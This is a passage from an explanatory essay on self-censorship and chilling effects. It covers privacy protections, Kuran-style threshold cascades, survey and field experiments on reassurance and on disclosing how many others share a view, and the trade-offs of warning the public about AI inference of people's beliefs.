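| Pseudonyms | The link to a name | Weaker than it was | Weaker than it was | Good unless they recognise the style |
| Secret ballots | Use, fear and distorted signals | Good for the choice, not for turnout | Good if officials keep it secret | Good |
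| Randomised response | Fear and distorted signals | Good | Good if people trust it | Good |

The union members in the United States had most to fear from the state, where the law protects them least.

### When an assurance comes too late

People may not speak freely again even after a danger is removed. Promising encryption in Karpa's Kazakh survey made no measurable difference, and the Connecticut letters about ballot secrecy clearly raised turnout only among people who had never voted. Assurances often come from the institution that people fear, and they remind people of the danger they are meant to dispel.

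Kuran's thresholds suggest another reason. In the version of the ten-person example in which nine speak, the thresholds are 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%, and speakers count themselves. If a new surveillance programme adds 20 points to every threshold above 0, up to a maximum of 100, the most cautious speaker stops. That leaves too few speakers for the next most cautious, and so on until only one person still speaks.

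A credible reform then halves the fear, leaving each threshold 10 points higher than at the start. Nobody starts speaking again, because the next person needs to see 20% speaking and sees only 10%. But if the thresholds had risen by only 10 points in the first place, all nine would have kept talking. The same level of fear can therefore go with an open debate or a silent one, depending on what came before, so preventing a scare may be much easier than repairing its effects.

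After a scare, telling people how many others share their view or are willing to speak may work better than promising them safety. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men in their Saudi sample privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Correcting this underestimate raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service by about nine percentage points. Morales and Samahita found a smaller effect on people's willingness to publish their opinions.

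Learning how many others plan to take part can also discourage people. Before a 2016 protest march in Hong Kong, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) told some students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Students who learned that more planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt less needed. If few people are willing to speak, an honest count will discourage the rest. People also have to believe the count, which is difficult if it comes from the council whose plans they oppose.

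### Could warnings make the silence worse?

Campaigners for these protections have to tell the public what AI can infer, which could frighten people who had never thought about it. In the Swiss experiment, a single news story about data collection made people slightly less comfortable sharing opinions, and more than half of Yu and colleagues' participants expected to be more careful online after seeing their own profiles. If fear causes most of the harm, a campaign against inference could do more damage than the inference software itself.

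But if no one warns the public about the risk, employers and agencies remain free to use AI's guesses about people's beliefs, and people may first hear of them through a scandal. Legislators have little reason to act without public concern. The Austrian students who learned how data collection works felt less chilled over time, so information doesn't always frighten people.

The content of the warning probably matters. "AI can tell how you vote" is alarming and mostly untrue for someone who has written a few short posts. A fairer warning would state that one post reveals very little, that years of posts reveal much more, and that labels for small minorities are usually wrong. It would also suggest what people can do, such as deleting old accounts. Even a fair warning would give some people new reasons to worry, including those whom software might mislabel. Researchers could compare the two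 by randomly assigning people to read the fair warning, the alarming one, or neither, then counting their posts over the following months.
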